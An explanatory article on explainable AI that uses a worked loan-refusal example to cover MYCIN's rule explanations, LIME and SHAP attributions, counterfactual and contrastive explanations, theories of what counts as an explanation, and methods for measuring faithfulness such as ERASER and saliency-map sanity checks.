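# How AI Systems Explain Their Decisions and Actions to Users

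## Users, AI systems and the question "why did it do that?"

People who deal with an AI system often see only its output. When a bank's software refuses a loan, a hospital's software suggests a diagnosis, or a coding assistant rewrites a file, the person affected may reasonably want to know why. An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why the system decided or acted as it did. Researchers have worked on producing explanations since the 1970s, and the field is now called explainable AI, or XAI. It belongs partly to computer science and partly to psychology and design, because an explanation can fail either by misdescribing the system or by being no use to the person who reads it.

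*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes four separate requirements. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The intended reader should understand these reasons, and they should correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has enough confidence in its output. The first requirement sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it by attaching a false and unreadable reason to every output.

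Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A medical program can give a wrong account of how it reached a correct diagnosis, or a correct account of how it reached a wrong one. Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" for the accuracy of an explanation and "plausibility" for its power to convince a reader.

### What users need to be clear about

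Explaining decisions is one part of making an AI product clear to its users. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from industry, journalism and research into 18 guidelines for designers, three of which concern clarity. A user should be able to tell what the system can do, how well it does it, and why it did what it did. An activity tracker can show what it does by listing the things it measures. A music service that introduces a song with "we think you'll like" hints that it may be mistaken. When a navigation app labels a suggested route "fastest route", the driver learns why the app chose it.

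Explainability concerns why a system did something, a question that usually comes up afterward, often because something looks wrong. It is easy to confuse with what the system can do. Designers who tried out an early wording of the guidelines mixed up "what it can do" and "why it did it" eight times, and Amershi and colleagues rewrote the guidelines to make the difference clearer. For example, a bank can truthfully tell an applicant that its model predicts repayment correctly nine times in ten, but the applicant still won't know why their loan was refused.

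To test whether the guidelines fitted real products, Amershi and colleagues assigned 20 popular products, including email services, navigation apps and shopping sites, to 49 interface design practitioners, who looked for places where the product followed or broke each guideline. The guideline about explaining why the system did what it did had one of the highest counts of violations and one of the lowest counts of "does not apply". Some testers found no explanation at all, and others found one that did not help. For example, an email service listed the factors that affect which messages it marks as important, and a tester asked, "Do each of these affect it equally?" A navigation app called its suggestion the best route but gave no criterion for "best". The researchers recruited the testers through mailing lists at one large software company, and the testers judged the products as designers.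 The counts are therefore good evidence that people can imagine wanting explanations in most products, but weaker evidence that the explanations would have helped them.

There can also be reasons to withhold an explanation. Amershi and colleagues point out that if search engines explained their rankings, web page authors could game them more easily. *Make clear why the system did what it did*, Microsoft's page on this guideline, warns that the mere presence of an explanation tends to raise users' trust, and they may then rely on the system when it is wrong.

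### A refused loan and the people who ask about it

Take an invented bank that scores its applicants with a simple formula:

score = 2 × (income in units of 10,000) − 3 × (number of missed payments) − 4 (if the postcode is flagged)

The bank approves a loan at a score of 3 or more. One applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and lives in a flagged postcode. Income adds 6 points, the missed payment subtracts 3 and the postcode subtracts 4. The total is −1, so the bank refuses the loan.

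The people who might ask why want different things. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by their goals and by what they already know. The applicant is a "subject", a person whom the decision affects. Subjects typically know little about lending or models, and they want to understand the refusal or contest it, which the law helps them do in some places. The loan officer is an operator, who knows lending well but hardly knows the model, and who has to decide whether to accept the score for this customer. A developer at the bank knows the model well but knows little about lending, and is looking for faults, such as a missed payment that the software counted twice. An auditor knows something about both and looks for patterns across thousands of applicants, such as whether the postcode penalty falls mostly on one ethnic group. The roles can overlap, since a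 developer may well do an auditor's work for a while.

Dhar and colleagues recommend giving operators and subjects statements about what would have changed the outcome, and giving developers an analysis of the model's internal parts. This design proposal is drawn from earlier literature and doesn't establish whether a loan officer who received the recommended kind of explanation would make better decisions.

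The wording of the question also matters. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, lists "why", "why not", "how", "what if" and "how to" among the questions that explanations address. The refused applicant could ask any of them. Answering "Why did you refuse me?" means explaining the decision already made, answering "what if I earned more?" means running the formula again, and answering "how do I get approved?" means providing a plan.

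Users may also ask about one output or about the system as a whole, and researchers call the corresponding explanations local and global. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, illustrates the difference with an app that identifies plants. "This app uses color, leaf shape, and other factors" describes the system in general, while a user who has just photographed a shrub wants to know which of its features led the app to label it poison oak. The guide notes that for complex models the reason for a prediction is often unknown or too complicated to put in a simple sentence. In that case, it advises designers to explain only what affects the user's trust and decisions.

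### From MYCIN to neural networks

Early systems had this difficulty in a milder form, or not at all. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules taken from experts. Each question it asked the physician came from a rule it was evaluating. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in programming code to help with debugging. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

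*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, and prints the rule it is evaluating: given those facts, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up to the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW moves down to the basis for a earlier finding. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

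Both commands read a "history tree" that the program built during the consultation. Each node recorded a goal, how MYCIN had pursued it (by asking the user or by trying rules), and which rules had failed and why. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The answers therefore came from the same rules and records that had produced the advice.

The answers were still not always good. Members of the project later complained that MYCIN lacked "support knowledge", meaning the medical reasons why a rule's conclusion follows from its premises. A student could learn which rule the program had used without learning why anyone should believe it. In a survey, 200 physicians ranked high-quality explanation first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program.

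MYCIN's method works by printing rules, and a neural network has no such rules. Training gives it numerical weights, up to billions of them, and a person can't find the reason for a decision by looking at one weight. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that the most accurate models on large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. By then such models were making decisions that mattered to people, and the 1970s question of why a system did something had returned, but printing rules could no longer answer it.

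People now ask that question of different kinds of system. A scoring model, like the bank's, turns a list of facts into a number or a category. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal from the current situation, as when a warehouse robot works out a route, and its users tend to ask why it chose one step over another. A language model produces text, so a user can ask it why in plain words. An agent, now usually a language model with tools, takes many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and the user may want a reason for any of them.

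### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

People often confuse transparency, interpretability and explainability, and Zhang and colleagues report that researchers frequently use the terms interchangeably. Transparency concerns what information about a system people can get. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's workings by inspecting the model itself. Explainability is the ability to give someone an explanation of what the system did.

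The bank's formula is about as interpretable as a model can be, since anyone who can multiply can check it. But if the bank keeps the formula secret and sends a letter that just says "declined", the applicant gains nothing from its interpretability. Conversely, a lender could be very transparent and publish every weight of a neural network, and no applicant could find the reason for a decision in them.

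Official usage differs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework that the agency is revising, uses "transparency" for what happened in the system, "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made that decision, including what the decision means to the user. By these definitions, the reason a bank gives an applicant would fall under interpretability.

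### The forms an answer can take

For scoring models, the most common answer is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text at random, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original, and presents the few largest weights as the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

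Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its 94% accuracy on test data did not reveal a problem, but the explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

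Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the expected output. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive attributions, only the Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable: the contributions sum exactly to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on that feature at least as much as before.

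For a weighted sum like the bank's, and assuming that the features vary independently, the calculation shrinks to one line: a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose that the bank's average applicant earns 40,000 and has half a missed payment, and that a quarter of applicants live in flagged postcodes. The average score is then 8 − 1.5 − 1 = 5.5. The refused applicant's contributions are:

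- income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- missed payment: −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5
- postcode: −4 × (1 − 0.25) = −3

The SHAP values add up to −6.5, which takes the average score of 5.5 down to the applicant's −1. Income counts against the applicant here, although it added 6 points to the score. Both figures are correct, because SHAP measures each feature against the average applicant. If the other applicants had earned 20,000 on average, the same income would have counted as +2.

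A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, rather than the contributions to the score. With either an income of 50,000 or an unflagged postcode, the applicant would have scored exactly 3 and the bank would have approved the loan. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 2, and the bank would still have refused.

LIME and SHAP attributions are post-hoc explanations, which means that a method produces them after the decision and need not have played any part in making it. A language model offers another kind, the self-explanation, in which the model that gave the answer also writes an account of why. The user only has to ask one more question, and the account reads well. However, the model writes it the same way it writes everything else, without a history tree that records how it reached the answer.

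Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Because the trace comes first, it could have shaped the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards could not. Users of commercial models usually cannot read the trace. Anthropic tells developers that they receive a summary of its model Claude's reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and that some settings leave out even the summary. In Anthropic's chat interface, users can open a "Thinking" section to read the summary, according to a company help page. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason users of its models o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning. People who run gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, can read the raw trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought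 in gpt-oss* rules this out "for the time being" for the models that the company hosts itself. Users who see only a summary cannot check what it leaves out.

For agents, another source is the action log, in which the surrounding software, not the model, records the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. McCanna, a developer who blogged in June 2026 about Anthropic's coding agent, found that a user could log a session's inputs, outputs and actions but could not recover the reasoning behind them from local files. If such an agent deletes a folder, the log will show the command that did it, but to learn why, the folder's owner has to read a summary or ask the model.

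## What counts as an explanation of a decision

A coding agent's log can show which command deleted a folder, but the owner may still ask why. Someone who asks why may want a causal explanation, a justification or a description of the procedure, and the refused loan shows how much these differ. A causal explanation identifies what produced the output. In this case, the applicant's postcode is flagged, which took off 4 points, and without the flag the applicant would have scored 3 and got the loan. A justification gives reasons why the output is right, for example that people in flagged postcodes have repaid less reliably, so lending there is riskier. A description of the procedure sets out how the bank treats every applicant, which here means the formula and the threshold.

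Any of these can hold without the others. If residents of flagged postcodes repay as reliably as anyone else, the postcode still caused the refusal, but the bank has no justification for it. If the applicant lost their job last week, that would be a good reason to refuse, even though it played no part in the score. Miller (2017) also separates cause from justification in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

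### MYCIN's missing justifications

The medical program MYCIN could print the rule behind its advice, but the printed rule sometimes explained little. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993), one of MYCIN's builders, recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay three months later on why one short rule was hard to understand. The rule forbade prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct.

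*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, explains why doctors avoid giving children tetracycline. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN's rule base contained none of this reasoning. If a physician asked why the program had ruled out tetracycline for a child, the rule was a true causal answer, but MYCIN could not explain why the rule held.

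The program omitted the steps from tetracycline to stained teeth because they are the same for every child, so going through them would not help a program that only has to reach the right prescription. Clancey adds that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave a rationale so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been reasoning that way.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had a cause but no justification. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the true answer to "why did you consider this disease first?" was often that somebody had typed that rule in earlier. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why", which are "how come?" and "what for?". The order of MYCIN's rules has only a "how come?" explanation, as does the roundness of planets, which results from physics. The roundness of ball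 bearings also has a "what for?" explanation, because somebody made them round for a reason.

Adding justifications also raises the problem of where to stop. An explanation could go from stained teeth to how the drug binds to bone, and then into chemistry. Clancey finds no natural limit to the detail, and observes that people feel satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most readers are satisfied with the teeth as a reason because they already understand why someone would mind having black ones.

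### Contrast, selection and conversation

Miller drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to review how people decide what to mention in an explanation. His best-known conclusion is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened (the "fact") rather than another that they expected (the "foil").

Miller illustrates this with an invented program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Suppose it labels a picture "fly". An explanation of why it did not choose "beetle" only needs to mention that the animal has five eyes and a beetle has two, because the two types match on every other feature. If the user expected "bee", the number of eyes is irrelevant, since bees also have five. The relevant differences are that the animal has no stinger and only two wings.

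The loan works the same way. Suppose a colleague with the same income as the applicant, and the same single missed payment, got a loan because they live in a different postcode. A neighbour in the applicant's flagged postcode, also with one missed payment, got a loan too because they earn 50,000. Postcode and income both explain the refusal, but an applicant who was thinking of the neighbour would learn nothing from hearing about the postcode.

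Researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the input that would lead to another outcome, while a contrastive one explains the difference between two outcomes. These are separate tasks when there are several possible outputs, as in the arthropod program, but nearly the same task when the decision is yes or no, as with the loan.

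Users often leave the foil unsaid, so the system has to guess it. Reading "why refused?" as "why refused rather than not refused?" doesn't help, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one instead. SHAP in effect does this when it measures each feature against the average applicant, whether or not the user had that comparison in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that there isn't always a foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about and want the whole chain of causes.

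Even with a clear foil, people mention only one or two of the causes, and their choice depends partly on the listener. In an experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, a man charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick causes that the listener didn't already know about.

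Miller also reports that statistical generalisations are unsatisfying explanations of single events unless they come with a cause. This makes it hard to explain the decisions of models that learn from data, because their rules are often generalisations of this kind. "People in your area default more often" may be the bank's entire reason for the postcode penalty, but the applicant will still wonder how it applies to them.

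Explaining is therefore a kind of conversation, in which a good contribution is true, relevant and no longer than it needs to be. On Miller's view, showing somebody a chain of causes is not yet explaining, even if they could work out an explanation from it. Wallis and Shortliffe similarly complained that MYCIN's answers took some account of the topic but none of who was asking or what they wanted to know. Most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. It is a reasonable guide to what users will expect from software, but it can't show that explanations built this way improve users' decisions.

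### Explaining relative to what the listener knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a formal definition of explanation that depends on the listener. It builds on a definition of cause. The usual test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it, but this test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and one match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still burn if either arsonist were removed, so by the usual test neither caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl allow the test to change other facts as well, within limits. Without the second match, the fire depends on the first, so the first arsonist counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

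Next, they represent what the listener knows by K, the set of all situations that the listener considers possible. In the simplest version, where the listener already knows the causal rules, a fact explains an event relative to K under four conditions:

1. The event occurs in every situation in K, so the listener takes it as established.
2. In every situation in K where the fact holds, it is enough to cause the event, in the sense just described.
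3. The fact has no superfluous parts.
4. The fact holds in some situations in K and fails in others, so the listener doesn't already know it.

Suppose that the loan applicant knows the formula and their own income of 30,000. They are unsure whether the bank has one or two missed payments on file, and whether their postcode is flagged. One missed payment and an unflagged postcode would have scored 3, so the refusal rules out that combination. K contains the other three:

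- one missed payment, flagged postcode: score −1
- two missed payments, unflagged postcode: score 0
- two missed payments, flagged postcode: score −4

"Your postcode is flagged" meets all four conditions. It is true in two of the situations and a cause of the refusal in both. But "we have two missed payments on file" also meets them, even though it is false, because this applicant has missed only one. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that people usually expect an explanation to be true. Their basic definition omits this requirement, but they show that it is easy to add.

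A listener who doesn't know the rule needs a different explanation. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to be told about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes cancer. Likewise, an applicant who knows the postcode rule needs to be told that their own postcode is flagged, while one who has read that their area is on a list of flagged postcodes needs to be told that the bank uses the list. The general definition covers both cases because it allows an explanation to combine a fact with causal information.

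It also means that some people cannot receive an explanation. An applicant who knows the formula, their income and their single missed payment can work out from the refusal that the postcode must be flagged. K then contains only one situation, so nothing in it is new to the applicant.

Explanations can also be partial. If Victoria comes back tanned from the Canary Islands, "she went to the Canaries" explains the tan only if the sun shone there. Otherwise she may have got it at a tanning salon. If the chance of sun, given her trip and her tan, is 0.9, Halpern and Pearl give the explanation a "goodness" of 0.9. They separately measure how likely the event was, before it happened, given the fact offered as an explanation. Oxygen is almost certainly present at a forest fire, but learning of it barely raises the chance that the forest burns. "You applied for a loan" is a poor explanation of a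 loan refusal for much the same reason. Explanations that do well on this second measure tend to be more specific and so less likely to be true, and the definition gives no rule for weighing the two measures against each other.

### Some hard cases

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network and answers the applicant by sending a complete list of the weights. The list is accurate and, together with the applicant's data, determines the decision, but it explains nothing to the applicant. Miller's account easily rules this out as an explanation, since nobody has selected anything or answered a question. Halpern and Pearl's definition has more trouble with it. Because the definition represents knowledge as a set of possible situations, it assumes that listeners have drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. An applicant who held the weights and their own data would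 already "know" why the network refused them, and condition 4 would leave nothing to explain. Real people can't do the arithmetic, so a usable account has to consider what they can work out as well as what they know.

A sound argument for a decision does not explain how a system reached it if the system never used that argument. Clancey describes a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible to infection. A student would learn more from this justification than from the rule, but MYCIN had not gone through any of those steps. A physician who mistook the argument for MYCIN's reasoning would wrongly expect the system to account for cases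 where a patient's circumstances meant that one of the steps did not hold.

When a decision has two sufficient causes, an explanation that mentions only one can mislead even if it is true. For example, a second applicant also earns 30,000 and lives in a flagged postcode but has missed two payments, for a score of −4. They would have scored 2 with no missed payments and 0 with an unflagged postcode, so the bank would have refused them either way. The missed payments and the postcode are both causes by Halpern and Pearl's test, and either could serve as an explanation to a listener who knew of neither. But if the bank mentions only the missed payments, the applicant may spend a year clearing their record and then be refused again. An applicant who wants the loan needs to know both causes, although one is enough for someone who only wants to know what went wrong.

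"Your score was too low" is also true, and the low score led directly to the refusal. This would inform an applicant who thought that a clerk had lost the form, but anyone who knows that the bank lends by score would already have inferred it. Halpern and Pearl remark that people often create explanations by naming something unexplained, as doctors do when they name a cluster of symptoms. "Low score" names the combined effect of income, missed payments and postcode, and the applicant was asking about those factors.

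### Must an explanation be true?

The list of weights and the unused medical argument suggest that neither truth nor helpfulness is enough to make something an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) describes the two philosophical positions behind this tension. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone can understand it, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for a particular explainer to give to a particular audience. The paper favours the pragmatic theory for AI because explanations are of little use if users cannot understand them, but it concedes that the theory needs some protection against becoming merely subjective.

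Philosophers call the requirement that explanations be true the factivity condition. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that many machine learning models make this condition impossible to meet. Páez thinks the field should aim for understanding instead, and that the best way to achieve it is to use simpler models that approximate the complicated one. LIME's weighted sum is an approximation of this kind.

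If an explanation doesn't have to be true, a false story can count as one because it is useful. Medical students long learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that the story still works as a memory aid, although biological research has discredited it. It does little harm, because the student only needs to remember the sign. But if a bank falsely told our applicant that it had reached its lending limit for the month, the applicant would go away satisfied, apply again next month and get the same answer. Miller points out that the explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and that the explainer might then care more about persuading than about giving the true cause.

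A defender of the pragmatic view can fairly reply that the bank's story serves the bank, and that only the listener's purposes count. But the defender then concedes much of the objection, because an applicant who wants to predict, contest or change the decision needs a true account of what made the difference.

A rule that explanations must be strictly true could leave some users with no explanation at all. A short account of the bank's formula can be exactly true, because leaving things out doesn't make a statement false, but there may be no short, exactly true account of a network with billions of weights. Truth also doesn't settle which explanation to give. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same decision even if both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. The choice between them has to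 depend on something other than truth, and the listener's purpose is the obvious candidate. Pragmatic accounts are therefore right about what to include and how far to simplify, but they are wrong if they let the listener's satisfaction decide whether an explanation is accurate. Researchers can at least try to measure accuracy separately.

Clancey later moved some way towards the pragmatic view. By 1993 he thought of a rule's justification as a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version given how people had used it, rather than as an objective truth about the rule. This view is easier to accept for justifications than for causes. People can reasonably disagree about whether a postcode penalty is justified, but whether it took 4 points off the score is a matter of fact.

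### Goals that rest on other goals

People's purposes for explanations also depend on one another. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, collected 29 goals from more than 100 publications, among them trust, fairness, legal compliance and user satisfaction. Most of the publications offered no empirical evidence for their claims that explanations would help with these goals. Langer and colleagues argue that explanations can serve any of these goals only by giving people information that improves their understanding of the system. That understanding then helps them judge whether the system is fair or use it well.

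*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) arranges the goals in a graph, where an arrow from one goal to another means that the first must hold before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. In this graph, trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness.

People can come to trust a system because of an inaccurate explanation, as Bove and colleagues warn, but an explanation must be faithful to what the system does to justify that trust. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model refused an applicant because of missed payments, when the postcode actually decided it. The officer may trust the model more, but that trust has no basis in what the model does, and the officer won't notice that it penalises a neighbourhood. Bove and colleagues conclude that developers should check faithfulness first, partly because they can do so without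 involving users.

The 2026 paper works through two examples. In one, a person oversees an AI system and has to catch its errors. They can be responsible for the outcome only if they know enough about the decision, can influence it, have control over their own actions and have suitable intentions. Explanations help if the overseer can understand them in time to act, which depends on more basic properties of the method that produces them. In the other, an auditor checks a system before it may enter the market. The final goals are legal compliance and informed consent, which depend on properties of the system such as fairness. The auditor uses explanations to examine these properties.

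The basic goals are often easier to test. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* finds established tests for faithfulness, whereas researchers widely discuss "understandability" and "effectiveness" without defining them precisely. Some of the arrows in its graphs are unconvincing. In the oversight example, the AI system's robustness depends on the robustness of its explanations, but a model can withstand odd inputs whether or not anybody explains it. The overseer's ability to check the system does depend on stable explanations. The paper presents the graphs as interpretations that other experts might draw differently, and says they still lack large-scale empirical validation.

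## Faithfulness and how it is measured

An explanation can be right or wrong about whether the postcode took 4 points off an applicant's score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They want researchers to evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is. To show the danger, they describe a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the convincing explanation attached to it describes how the program reasoned.

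An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject tests that compare a model's explanations with human-written ones, because such tests reward the model for reasoning as people think it should. They also reject asking people to rate faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so trust the right answers more, yet the highlights would never show what the model had relied on. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly treats utility, or how far an explanation helps someone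 reach a goal, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. They thought researchers were wasting effort on such counterexamples. They considered it more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, and whether that is good enough for the intended use.

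### Computation and behaviour

The phrase "reasoning process" can be read in two ways. A faithful explanation could be one that matches the computation the model carried out, or one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second reading.

In the loan example, "you missed a payment" matches the computation, because the formula subtracted 3 points for it. But an applicant who expected a clean record to bring approval would be wrong, because the score would then be 2 and the bank requires 3. "Your postcode is flagged" also matches the computation, and an unflagged postcode would have raised the score to 3, which is enough for the loan.

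An explanation can also predict behaviour without matching the computation. Suppose the bank works out the score for every possible combination of facts in advance and stores the results in a table, so that the software now only looks up a row. The explanation "The postcode takes off 4 points" still predicts every score correctly, but the software no longer subtracts anything.

Whether an explanation of the refusal is faithful depends on what the applicant takes it to mean. "You missed a payment" is faithful if they take it to mean that the missed payment counted against them, but not if they take it to mean that it decided the outcome. The explanation that cites the postcode is faithful in both senses, although a higher income could also have reversed the decision.

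Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) conclude in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. Anyone measuring it has to decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Researchers have made these decisions differently.

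### Deleting what the explanation points to

If an explanation says that certain words produced an answer, deleting them should make a difference. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer on the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out, known as the rationale. Then:

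comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became less confident without the rationale. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score means the rationale alone kept the model nearly as confident as the full text did.

The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model reads a film review containing the words "excellent", "superb" and "moving". It starts at a 0.50 probability that the review is positive, adds 0.35 if the review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and adds 0.10 for "moving". It gives the full review a probability of 0.95.

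| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 |
| "moving" | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 |

"Excellent" is the better rationale by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness, because "superb" still supports the same prediction when "excellent" is removed. A rationale with both words would score well on both measures, at 0.35 and 0.10.

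Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting a few. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the drops in the model's confidence. They also scored words at random for comparison. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against source texts, the average drop was 0.212 for words ranked by LIME and 0.034 for words ranked at random. For words ranked by the model's attention weights, which set how strongly the network draws on each word, the drop was 0.037, only slightly more than for random ranking. On film reviews, attention scores matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME's scores did, but deleting the words with the highest attention scores reduced the model's confidence less.

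A model's confidence can drop even when the deleted words didn't matter, because deletion can leave a garbled text unlike its training data. One alternative, called ROAR, retrains the model on data without the supposedly important features, but the retrained model is not the one that made the decision.

Researchers can't simply delete an entry from a table of data, because the model needs some value in its place. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) examines how this affects explanations. The study used complete medical data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. It hid the results of up to four costly tests, such as brain scans, and had a model predict whether each person would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Across five ways of handling the missing data, 12% to 23% of the total attribution weight went to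 tests whose results the model had not received. With all four tests missing, the share was 28% to 45%.

Kamalov counts this as a failure of faithfulness. The attribution may still describe the computation reasonably well, since the model did use the substituted values, but a doctor who reads that a brain scan contributed to the prognosis will assume that there was a scan. Kamalov could also restore the hidden results and see what changed. Language models had written reports from the attributions, and even when their instructions named the missing tests, only 27% to 41% of their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct. Checking the statements against the prediction model before issuing the report raised this share considerably.

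### Scrambling the model

Explanations of image classifiers are often heatmaps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. A heatmap that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird", but software that outlines shapes in any picture would produce something similar. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and produced a new heatmap after each step. Since the weights hold everything the network has learned, a heatmap that depends on them should change substantially.

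Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same heatmap however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. The heatmaps from two others, plain gradients (which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output) and GradCAM, did change. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, soon bore no relation to the original ones. The heatmaps that barely changed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any information about the network.

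In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network gave the shuffled label for over 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted much of the handwritten digit in a test picture, as if the network had learned what digits look like.

These tests can show that a method is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of coloured dots would pass, because changing the weights would change the pattern. The tests also cannot be used to judge an individual explanation, since they evaluate only the method that produced it.

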